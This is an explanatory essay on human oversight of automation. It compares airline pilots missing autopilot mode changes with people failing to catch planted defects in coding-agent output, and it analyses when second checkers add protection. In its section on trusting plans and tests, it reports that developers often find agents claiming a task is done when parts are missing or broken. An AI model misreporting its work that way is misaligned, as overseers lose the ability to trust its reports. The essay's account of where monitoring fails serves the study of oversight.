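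Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had already received enough help in 7%. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And people who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the beginning.

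The survey by Wu and colleagues partly supports each side. Of the developers surveyed, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and the researchers found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. Even this does not prove complacency, because people who watch the work closely might reasonably pay less attention to prompts.

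The number of interventions alone cannot show how closely people supervise an agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as a good sign. The number can fall because the agent has improved or because people have stopped looking, and it can rise because people are paying closer attention or because the agent has become worse.

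The missing figure is the share of the agent's mistakes that people stop in time. If experienced users catch a larger share than newcomers on equally difficult work, Anthropic's interpretation is right. If they interrupt more but catch a smaller share, complacency is the better explanation.

Researchers could measure this by planting harmless mistakes in the agent's work at random moments, including in sessions with automatic approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planted errors as direct evidence of whether oversight is working. It also suggests tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often, but warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Without planted errors, a drop in review time would be ambiguous, because a skilled supervisor may simply need less time. *Habituation at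 the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers of finished agent code approve more and comment less as they gain experience, which is ambiguous for the same reason.

In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), 15% of sessions by people who seemed to be novices at their task ended in success that could be confirmed from the record, such as passing tests. The figure was 28–33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knows exactly what a script should do may count as an expert even when using Claude Code for the first time.

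## Autopilot mode changes that pilots did not notice

A tester in Anthropic's experiment who approved a dangerous command may have skipped the text, or may have read it without realising what the command would do. Anthropic recorded only the answer, so its figures don't show which happened. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens came closer to identifying the causes in a study of airline pilots published in 2007. They recorded where the pilots looked and what they did, then tested their knowledge of the automation.

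### Twenty pilots on a flight to Los Angeles

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the study's design when the analysis was just beginning. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400. Each flew for about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that did not move, using real airline checklists and procedures. The participant was the pilot flying and the other pilot acted as an experimenter, so the results, like those on missed altitude calls, describe individual pilots and not crews.

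The researchers built several problems into the flight. A controller took the aircraft off its stored route and later changed its cruise altitude, and each time the pilot had to put the automation back into the right mode. Three other times, the researchers replaced a mode label with one that made no sense for that part of the flight.

### How a new cruise altitude cancelled the descent

The cruise altitude change involved vertical navigation (VNAV), the function that flies the climb, cruise and descent in the stored flight plan. The flight management computer calculates a descent path that the aircraft can follow with its engines at or near idle, as MITRE's *Intro VNAV* (2010) explains. This path leaves the cruise altitude at a point called the top of descent.

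In cruise, the mode label normally reads VNAV PTH, for "path". The aircraft flies level and starts down by itself at the top of descent. In the simulator, the pilot received a new cruise altitude and entered it in the computer, which changed the mode to VNAV ALT, for "altitude". A green box surrounded the new label for ten seconds, as it does after any mode change. In level cruise, the aircraft flies the same way in both modes, but in VNAV ALT it does not start down at the top of descent unless the pilot has taken an extra step to restore VNAV PTH.

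Pilots plan on roughly three nautical miles of travel for each thousand feet of descent, so an airliner covering eight miles a minute is about 2,700 feet too high one minute after missing the top of descent. The crew can descend more steeply, for example by extending the speedbrakes, but if they wait too long they can no longer meet the altitude limits on the arrival.

No alarm sounds when the autopilot switches to VNAV ALT, because nothing has failed. In an example from Mumaw and colleagues, a controller asks a crew to stay at cruise altitude past the top of descent, and VNAV ALT is the normal mode for doing so. The mode is wrong only if the pilot expects the aircraft to descend.

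Only four of the 20 pilots restored VNAV PTH in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT label during cruise and did nothing about it. The remaining seven either never looked at it or had gaps in their eye-tracking data. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots whose aircraft stayed level were surprised.

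### Where the pilots looked

The pilots looked at the mode labels only 2.5% of the time on average, according to *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), an FAA-funded report. They spent 31% of the time on the primary flight display as a whole, mostly on speed, altitude, attitude and vertical speed, and another 25% on the navigation display. A glance at a mode label lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

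A share of 2.5% is not necessarily too low, since a label takes little time to read and may stay the same for many minutes. It works out at about four glances a minute. If the pilots had spaced these evenly, they would have looked at almost every new label within 20 seconds. They did not come close, as the figures from Mumaw and colleagues show:

| Type of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
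|---|---|
| Selected by the pilot | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

Pilots therefore failed to verify about a third of their own selections. This matters because pressing a button does not always determine what the automation will do. *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2001) found that the VNAV button could start any of six behaviours during descent and approach. If the aircraft later flew too fast on the descent path, typically by 20 knots, VNAV switched by itself from following the path to controlling speed. Cockpit displays generally did not show that threshold.

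Other studies differ on how often pilots look at the labels. In Dill and Young's NASA simulator study of approaches, which Sarter summarises, the pilot monitoring looked at them every 4.1 seconds on average and the pilot flying every 9.5 seconds. Some of those approaches included bad weather or equipment failures, which may have made the crews more watchful than pilots in cruise.

Sherry and colleagues explain why pilots might neglect the mode labels. Pilots mainly work out what VNAV is doing from the aircraft's altitude, vertical speed, pitch and thrust, and they are surprised when these do not match what they expect. This is sensible because the aircraft's movement is what ultimately matters, but it gives no warning of a mode whose effects come later. In cruise, the altitude and vertical speed are the same in VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT, so pilots can tell only from the label that an aircraft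 in VNAV ALT will miss its descent.

Pilots who watch the basic values can miss a mode change even when it alters those values. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett had 12 airline pilots fly simulated approaches. On one approach, an experimenter triggered a different mode from the one the pilot had commanded, and the aircraft began to descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice this before the aircraft was well off its intended path.

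### Three reasons for missing a mode change

Some pilots did not look at the label. They need a display that attracts their attention, or a firm habit of checking after every selection. The green box was already meant to make changes stand out, but pilots still missed about a third of them. The cockpit layout may also contribute to missed changes, because pilots select modes on one panel and read the result on another display, a separation Mumaw listed as a concern in 2000.

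Other pilots looked at the mode label but did not work out what it implied. A pilot might define VNAV ALT correctly and still not connect it with a descent twenty minutes away. A brighter label would do little for someone who has already read it. This pilot needs help seeing the consequence, for example from a vertical situation display, which shows the flight path from the side. Saying aloud what the aircraft will do next, and not just the name of the mode, might also help.

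A pilot may also not know what the mode does, and the remedy then is better training or simpler automation. Sherry and colleagues described a typical VNAV function that selects its target altitude from 16 possibilities and its target speed from 26. Airlines taught only the basics and in effect left pilots to discover the rest and tell each other. Mumaw similarly complained that training concentrated on how to operate the automation and neglected why and when to use each mode. Sherry and colleagues favoured a redesign in which each button produces one behaviour, so pilots have less to memorise.

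Eye-tracking cannot show whether the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT did not understand the mode or failed to apply what they knew, so the researchers also asked participants how each VNAV mode behaves. A pilot who can explain VNAV ALT but did nothing about it probably failed to think through the consequence, while one who cannot explain it needs to learn how it works. But the test came after the flight, so some pilots may already have learned the answer from the missed descent. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that both problems occurred.

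### What eye-tracking cannot show

Gaze data may not show whether a pilot who read a label understood it. The nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT would have counted as successful monitors if judged by gaze alone. Their failure became visible only because the situation required an action that they did not take.

The gap between looking and responding was even larger for the false labels. Each stayed on the display for several minutes, and Mumaw and colleagues count 31 cases in which a pilot looked at a false label, but only one in which the pilot called it out as wrong. The other pilots may not have taken in the text or may not have known that it was wrong. Some may have noticed the error and said nothing, since the false labels did not affect how the aircraft flew.

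Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why a pilot's gaze may not match their attention. A pilot can face a display while concentrating on a complicated radio instruction or thinking about a holiday. Expectations can also cause pilots to overlook errors, as in the crash of Spanair flight 5022, where a visual check before take-off missed a wrong flap setting. Pilots can also notice a moving speed or altitude scale without looking directly at it, but peripheral vision is much less likely to help with a small text label. The absence of a glance is therefore fairly good evidence that a pilot missed a mode change, but a glance is weak evidence that the pilot understood it.

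Longer glances can accompany either better recall or confusion, so glance length alone does not show whether a pilot has understood an instrument. Sarter describes an experiment in which five 777 pilots had to recall what their instruments had shown. They had tended to look 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the items they remembered, which suggests that pilots remember little from very short glances. But in Dill and Young's study, glances of more than eight seconds at the mode labels occurred when pilots seemed unsure what the label meant.

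Callouts are unreliable because pilots can announce a mode without having checked it. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked pilots' eyes on 12 simulated 737 flights between Amsterdam and London. According to Mumaw and colleagues, the pilots called out 146 mode changes but spoke before looking at the mode label in 114 of them. They may have been announcing what they expected to see.

Mumaw and Billman consider the right control action the best evidence that a pilot noticed and understood the mode, since it usually requires both. But when the mode is correct, the right response is usually to do nothing, which is also what an inattentive pilot does. Researchers therefore need situations like the cruise altitude change, in which an attentive pilot has to act. The same problem arises when researchers track the gaze of people supervising a coding agent.

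### Little guidance on where to look

Pilots get little instruction in how to monitor their displays. For her FAA-funded work, Sarter held three discussion groups in 2021 with 12 airline pilots, instructors, designers and other specialists. They said that visual scanning was not a standard part of most training programmes. Airlines tend to assume that new pilots already scan well, and instructors step in only when a pilot has obvious trouble. Instructors sit behind the pilots and cannot see where they are looking.

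Participants also thought the scanning instruction pilots did receive was often too narrow. Pilots might only be told to follow the flight director, a cue on the primary flight display that shows how to steer. One participant said this turns into "a stare and not a scan".

The written guidance Sarter collected mostly describes the desired result, such as being diligent about changes to the flight path, but does not explain how to achieve it. Some of it also conflicts. A 1996 FAA report noted that some manufacturers and airlines recommended calling out every mode change, while others considered this burdensome and possibly distracting.

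Part of the difficulty is that researchers do not know what to recommend. Mumaw and colleagues describe a study of manual approaches in which the four best pilots spent more time than the others looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is pitched or banked. In another study, with the autopilot on, pilots who wrongly continued a bad approach looked at the attitude indicator more than those who abandoned the landing. The right amount of attention evidently depends on the situation, so a fixed target for attention to each instrument would not make sense.

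Twelve people are too few to represent the whole industry, and they spoke before the FAA published its 2022 guidance, which asks airlines to teach pilots to interpret mode labels and predict what comes next. Regulators have since put more emphasis on monitoring training, but Sarter concluded in 2024 that existing guidance was rather broad.

### Evidence that nothing marks as important

The VNAV ALT label was in plain view, and the green box showed that it was new. But the same box appears after every mode change, and harmless changes are far more common, so pilots cannot use it to tell which change will matter half an hour later. Björklund and colleagues counted 521 mode changes on their 12 flights, or about 43 per flight.

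A failure can therefore be silent even when the evidence is on the screen, if nothing marks that evidence as important. The person then has to recognise its importance from their own knowledge of what should happen next. The programmer with the eleven files had to do this because the invoice script's name looked no different from the other ten.

Adding an alarm is hard because the automation would need some information about what the person wants. For VNAV ALT, the flight plan already contains some of that information, so a display could warn pilots when the plan includes a descent that the current mode will not start. But pilots would also see this warning whenever a controller had deliberately kept them high.

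## Hidden defects in a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a coding agent, using methods much like those the 747 researchers had used with pilots. They planted defects in the agent's code, recorded participants' eye movements, heart rate, typing and tests, and then worked out where each person's checking had gone wrong.

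### Six short tasks, two with hidden defects

Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks in Python. In every task, the participant asked the agent to write one function, a self-contained piece of code that turns an input into a result. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. The participant could then read it, edit it, run it on examples or ask the agent about it. Before participants could hand the function over, it had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

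The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one that passed the checks despite a silent defect, and one that visibly failed them, with a comment pointing out the problem. The order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw how their three functions had actually performed.

In one task, called Billing, the agent had to write a function that adds up what each member owes. Approved charges should increase the total, refunds should reduce it, and cancelled charges should not count. The agent's code treated refunds like cancelled charges and ignored them, so a member who had paid $50 and got it all back would still show a total of $50. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly. A participant had to try a charge with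 an equal refund and see that the total was not zero, or spot the mistake by reading the code.

### How many defects participants caught

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), but the rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people caught the one in Billing, while only one of 12 caught the one in a task about class timetables. The code in that task merged overlapping classes, but it also merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. The 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, and a different six could have given a very different figure.

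The share of silent defects that people resolved rose with their self-rated programming skill, from 17% among the six beginners to 39% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% among the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that people who miss a silent defect may never find out, so they can delegate work for months without learning what they overlook.

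Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference in checking time was less than the full 5 minutes. Spending longer on a task also didn't guarantee catching the defect. Participants spent more time on the timetable task than on Billing (8.7 minutes against 6.1) but caught far fewer defects in it.

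These results may not apply directly to professional work. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, with an average age of 25, and the researchers paid them for their time, but nothing depended on the code. One participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious. On the other hand, a single function is short enough to read in full, and a third of the tasks contained a hidden defect. Professionals have more at stake but also much more to check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers said large or multi-file changes were difficult to review, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

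### Confidence in code that was wrong

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the function met all its requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a silent defect (79%), they chose 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was only slightly higher when they had caught the defect (4.30) than when they had missed it (4.12). A team leader who asked these reviewers how confident they were would have learned very little about whether the code worked.

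Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Sixteen participants caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. However, people who usually gave themselves high ratings did not spend more time or run more tests than people who gave themselves low ones. The rating might therefore help someone notice that they have checked less than usual, but it is not useful for comparing reviewers. Participants also gave the rating at the end of the task, when those who had found a defect had a reason to think they had been thorough.

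People's confidence in their checking may come partly from trust in the tool. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of researchers who program with AI, found that this confidence was almost unrelated to how many checking methods they reported (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). These are modest correlations between self-reports, but they are consistent with the experiment's results.

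Programmers are also overconfident when the code is very short. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that a function's result must meet. The programmers recognised 74% of the valid assertions as valid but only 49% of the faulty ones as faulty. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations raised confidence from 3.99 (with no explanation) to 4.25, and led to worse judgements than accurate explanations did. This is a concern for agent supervision because agents usually deliver their work with a summary.

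A clearer display can have a similar effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web. They were right 73% of the time with the ordinary log and screenshots, and 77% with a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met or not, and linked it to the evidence. With only 12 people, that difference is too small to mean much. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the old one, though the size of this effect is also very uncertain. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed, because the display showed one whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even mistakenly.

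### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues coded the participants' messages and tests to see how far each attempt to check the code had got. The last column of the table shows where the 43 unresolved defects dropped out:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Unresolved defects that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| Required checks | 71 | 6 |
| Some further checking | 65 | 23 |
| A check on a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 |
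| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognising the defect | 30 | 4 |
| Fixing it | 26 | 0 |

Participants resolved two more defects without a check aimed at a specific risk, which brings the total to 28.

Few participants skipped checking entirely. The largest group of failures, 23 of 43, came from people who checked the code only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In Billing, someone could run ten examples without finding out whether the code handled refunds correctly, if none of the examples included a refund. A more successful participant, working on a task about merging duplicate tags, noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capitalization, so they tested it themselves and found that the code failed.

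Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had evidence that exposed it, but they had more difficulty thinking of the right test.

Whether a check counts as general or specific is partly a matter of judgement. One researcher classified all the material, and a second independently classified about a quarter of it and agreed with the first 75% of the time. Someone who read the code carefully without typing or asking anything would also have left little record of doing so.

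### Trusting the plan and the tests

Experienced developers use some of the same shortcuts in their own work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most of them seldom watched an agent while it worked. They focused on agreeing on a plan with it beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards.

When reviewing, several developers trusted the plan to describe accurately what the agent would do. One said they looked at the plan and the end result and did not care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading if the agent follows the plan. But while reading the plan can catch misunderstandings, it can't catch a mistake the agent makes in carrying out a sound plan. For example, a plan for the Billing function could correctly include subtracting refunds from the total, and the code could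 still leave them out.

An earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues points to the same weakness. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements. However, the two displays were used for different tasks, and only 12 people took part.

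The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also took passing tests as proof that code was correct. One found test results easier to review than code. Another thought people could stop reading the code, but only if they reviewed the tests and made sure the tests covered everything the software had to do. The checks in *Looks Fine to Me* did not meet that condition. Participants knew this, but one said afterwards that they had assumed the solution was correct because the checks and test cases had passed.

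Tests written by the agent can miss defects, because an agent that misunderstands a requirement may build the same mistake into both the code and the tests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of developers said they relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code. An agent's report that it has finished is even weaker evidence, because 41% said agents often claimed to be done when parts were missing or broken.

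Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of code agents produce, rather than laziness. Some developers did not use them. One read and approved every line because colleagues who had to connect their own systems to the code relied on that developer to know how it worked. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews show that skilled people use these shortcuts, but do not show how common the shortcuts are or how often they let a defect through.

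### After a visible failure

Seeing the agent fail seemed to make participants more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, compared with one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This pattern is consistent with complacency if a single good result is enough to restore trust.

However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and three more catches would have raised the rate to 36%, close to the overall average. The silent defect was also always the last task of the round for these six, so they may have been tired or keen to finish. Across all silent defects, participants resolved about the same share before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). The difference between the two sequences remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result only suggestive.

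Participants improved much more clearly between the two rounds, catching 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They went beyond the required checks in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but in the second their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. When they had evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

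The feedback between the rounds may have caused this improvement. One participant had thought all three functions were fine, learned that one had failed, and began to suspect a trap in the questions. But by the second round, participants had also practised on three tasks and knew what kind of requirements to expect. Everyone received the feedback, so there was no group without it to show how much of the improvement came from practice. Average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09, although many participants had just learned that they had been wrong.

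### Eye movements, heart rate and pauses in typing

If sensors could detect when a supervisor had stopped paying proper attention, software could prompt that person to look again. Most of the signals in the experiment were of little use for detecting this.

The gaze analysis measured how often and how far people's eyes moved, but not whether they looked at the faulty line. People made 167 fixations (brief stops of the gaze) a minute when they missed a defect, compared with 147 when they resolved one. This gap seems to reflect differences between people rather than how well they were checking, because the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute on the task where they succeeded. Even a perfect record of what someone looked at would not show whether they understood it, as Mumaw and Billman argue about pilots.

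Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish correct code from defective code, or resolved defects from missed ones. Signs of physical arousal fell gradually over the session, probably because participants got used to the laboratory. Averages over a whole task could also hide brief suspicion.

Pauses in typing were a better sign of whether participants resolved the defect. On tasks where they resolved it, participants spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. The amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish the two kinds of task. People who stop typing may be reading the code, going back to the requirements or thinking of a case to test. They may also be daydreaming, so a pause alone does not prove good supervision.

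### Comparing code reviewers with the 747 pilots

Some of the pilots never looked at the mode label, some looked but did not work out what it implied, and some may not have known what the mode did. All three problems also occur among the code reviewers, but the first takes a different form.

In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, the participant never produced evidence that exposed the defect. This was not necessarily a failure to look, since the faulty code was in the editor the whole time and some participants may have read it more than once. A pilot knows where the mode label is and can learn to check it after every selection, but a code reviewer first has to work out which requirement the agent might have got wrong. Highlighting all the new code would do little to help with that, much as the green box did little for the pilots. A list of requirements that no test has covered might help more.

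The second problem was less common among the reviewers. In five of the 43 cases, a participant had evidence of the defect but did not understand what it meant, whereas nine of the 16 pilots who failed to correct the mode had looked at the label. The reviewers' evidence was easier to interpret, because a test that returns $50 instead of zero shows the consequence directly, while the label VNAV ALT looks harmless until the aircraft fails to descend.

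Lack of knowledge probably contributed too, since beginners caught the fewest defects. One participant had understood the expected output but not all of the code that produced it. Experienced developers can have the same problem when they use an unfamiliar language. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature in Go after not knowing the language a month earlier. The developer had read every line and found nothing that looked wrong.

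The 747 researchers asked pilots afterwards how each mode behaves, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report a similar test of whether participants understood the defective code. They could have asked people who missed the Billing defect what the faulty line does with a refund. The answers would have separated those who could not follow the code from those who had not thought to check refunds.

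## Cross-checking on sixty airline flights

The 747 pilots and the code reviewers had nobody checking their work. Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit partly so that one can catch what the other misses, and software teams review each other's code for the same reason. Ben Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights from the jumpseat, a spare cockpit seat, to find out how well cross-checking works. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports what he saw.

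### Fifteen deviations per flight

The flights belonged to three airlines and lasted two hours on average. Berman studied each airline's manual beforehand and noted every departure from procedure that he could see, however small. He and Dismukes call these departures "deviations" and mostly avoid the word "error" because some were sensible. A pilot who makes an altitude callout late because a controller is talking has deviated from procedure but may have made the right choice.

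Berman recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight, with a range of one to 38. Of these, 194 involved checklists and 391 involved monitoring. The other 314 involved primary procedures, which cover operating the aircraft itself, including setting up its systems, programming the automation and dealing with controllers.

Of the 899 deviations, 161 (18%) were trapped. The pilot who had not made the deviation caught 63% of these, or about 11% of all deviations. Air traffic controllers caught 17 and Berman caught 11. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a first officer who swapped the digits of an assigned heading while the captain was taxiing onto the runway. The captain did not check the entry, so Berman spoke up.

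### Visible mistakes and invisible lapses

Crews caught some kinds of deviation far more often than others:

| Deviation | Trapped |
|---|---|
| Required verification omitted | 1 of 113 (1%) |
| Callout late or omitted | 12 of 211 (6%) |
| Poor coordination between the pilots | 5 of 56 (9%) |
| Checklist item answered without looking | 7 of 43 (16%) |
| Problem using the flight management computer | 16 of 40 (40%) |
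| Aircraft system set up wrongly | 32 of 62 (52%) |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 25 of 33 (76%) |
| Problem using the autopilot's control panel | 14 of 18 (78%) |

Dismukes and Berman suggest that crews catch deviations that have obvious consequences. A controller who hears a wrong reply can correct it, and a wrong setting on the autopilot panel may soon turn the aircraft the wrong way. A skipped check usually has no visible effect. On one flight, the first officer set a new altitude and announced it, but the captain was distracted by conversation and did not check the display. The altitude was correct, so nothing alerted either pilot to the missed check.

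The contrast between 1 of 113 and 25 of 33 comes partly from the definitions. A pilot can correct a wrong setting minutes later, but a callout is useful only at a particular moment. To trap a missed verification, one pilot would have to check whether the other had checked, and crews have little time for that. Even so, a crew can lose much of its protection against errors without noticing.

### Checklist answers given without looking

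On most checklists, the pilot monitoring reads out each item, and the pilot flying checks it and gives a set reply. In 43 cases, a pilot replied without effectively checking the item. One captain answered "Closed" to "Doors?" while looking at his flight bag, but a cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the error. Another captain looked at a switch and said it was on when it was off.

Dismukes and Berman think pilots gave some of these answers from memory. A pilot who set a switch a few minutes ago may confuse this flight with one of the many earlier flights on which the switch was set correctly. Expectation can also affect what a pilot sees, which would explain how the second captain misread the switch. Because the items are nearly always in the right position, a pilot who stops checking them properly gets no feedback, so the habit of checking can weaken over years without the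 pilot realising.

The same applies to the "one thousand to go" callout, which Dismukes and Berman estimate pilots missed about a third of the time. Pilots often made the callout only after an automatic chime had sounded at the same point, so it no longer provided a separate check. The miss rate is similar to the 25% in the 747 simulator, although the two studies counted misses differently.

These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. Berman inferred where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads and did not interview them about their deviations.

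### Speaking up to a captain

Monitoring captains trapped 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, but monitoring first officers trapped only 12.1% of captains' deviations. Berman, observing from the jumpseat, could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or noticed as many but kept quiet.

Earlier simulator studies by Judith Orasanu, Ute Fischer and colleagues, summarised by Dismukes and Berman, suggest that first officers keep quiet about some errors. Captains tended to correct first officers with commands, while first officers tended to hint. First officers were also less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. But pilots of both ranks most often said they had stayed silent because the error was too minor to mention. The next most common reason was that they hadn't noticed it.

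Staying silent about small slips can be reasonable. A first officer who points out every one may make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so may discourage the first officer from speaking at all. But pilots cannot always tell at the time which slips are trivial. Familiarity between pilots may help, since crews on their first day together made 18.6 deviations per flight and other crews made 13.9.

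### Why 18% overstates the problem

Pilots performed the great majority of checks properly. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses per flight, and pilots could deviate on each in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1% of opportunities.

The researchers traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 flights. Of these, 460 (89%) had no discernible outcome beyond weakening a safeguard, and 44 (8.5%) left the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly.

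Dismukes and Berman cite two studies that found higher trapping rates. Crews trapped 36% of errors in an observational study by Klinect and colleagues, and detected and managed 63% in a simulator study by Thomas and Petrilli. Berman deliberately recorded very minor deviations that other observers would probably have ignored. For primary procedures alone, the trapping rate on his flights was 35%, close to the 36% that Klinect and colleagues found. The 18% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a pilot would catch a colleague's dangerous mistake.

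Some of the untrapped deviations were serious, however. Airlines require crews to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not at the right speed, descent rate and configuration by a set height, usually 500 or 1,000 feet. Nine crews reached that height without meeting the requirements, and eight continued to land. All eight stabilised the aircraft before touchdown, though one did so only at 200 feet.

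Berman was the only observer, so there was no way to check whether someone else would have recorded the same deviations. He probably missed some while taking notes. The pilots also knew he was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### Two people watching the same automation

A second person may add less when both people rely on automation to alert them. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs with people working alone, and Skitka's NASA report *Automation* gives the details. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In a simple flight simulation, they followed a moving target and responded to gauges and to points on a map. An automated aid announced most events, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map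 were always right.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If two people had each missed about 31% of the unannounced events independently, a pair would have missed only about 10%.

Skitka discusses social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the responsibility. She cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as they did alone. But her own experiment put the co-pilot at a disadvantage, because the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through and only the pilot could press the buttons. Trained airline crews might do better, although Skitka reports that professional pilots in two-person crews also made these errors in a parallel NASA study, which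 had no solo pilots for comparison.

Warning participants about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice unannounced events.

Two pilots can also both look away from the same instrument. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews during simulated arrivals at London Heathrow. The table shows how many seconds each pilot spent looking at two displays during a 375-second part of the arrival:

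| Display and pilot | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, pilot flying | 213 | 48 |
| Attitude, pilot monitoring | 58 | 40 |
| Navigation, pilot flying | 18 | 52 |
| Navigation, pilot monitoring | 36 | 50 |

With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked at the attitude display much less. The pilot monitoring did not compensate and also looked at it less. Together they spent 88 seconds on it, so for at least 287 of the 375 seconds neither pilot looked at it. Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring and suggests it may explain some accidents that investigators attributed to inadequate monitoring.

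The figures are totals, so they do not show how often both pilots looked at the same display at the same moment. Pilots also have good reason to concentrate on navigation during a busy arrival while the autopilot controls the aircraft's attitude. The risk is that the autopilot disconnects while both pilots are looking elsewhere and neither notices a warning.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose, for illustration, that two checkers each miss 25% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses a quarter of the errors that get past the first, so together they miss 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, rather than the 25% they would miss if they both missed the same errors.

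Now suppose their misses are correlated, so that an error missed by one is more likely to be missed by the other. If each checker's miss rate is *p* and the correlation is *r*, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With a miss rate of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss an error is 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.1875, or about 15.6%. The second checker still catches 75% of all errors, but it catches only 37.5% of the errors that the first one missed, compared with 75% if their misses were independent.

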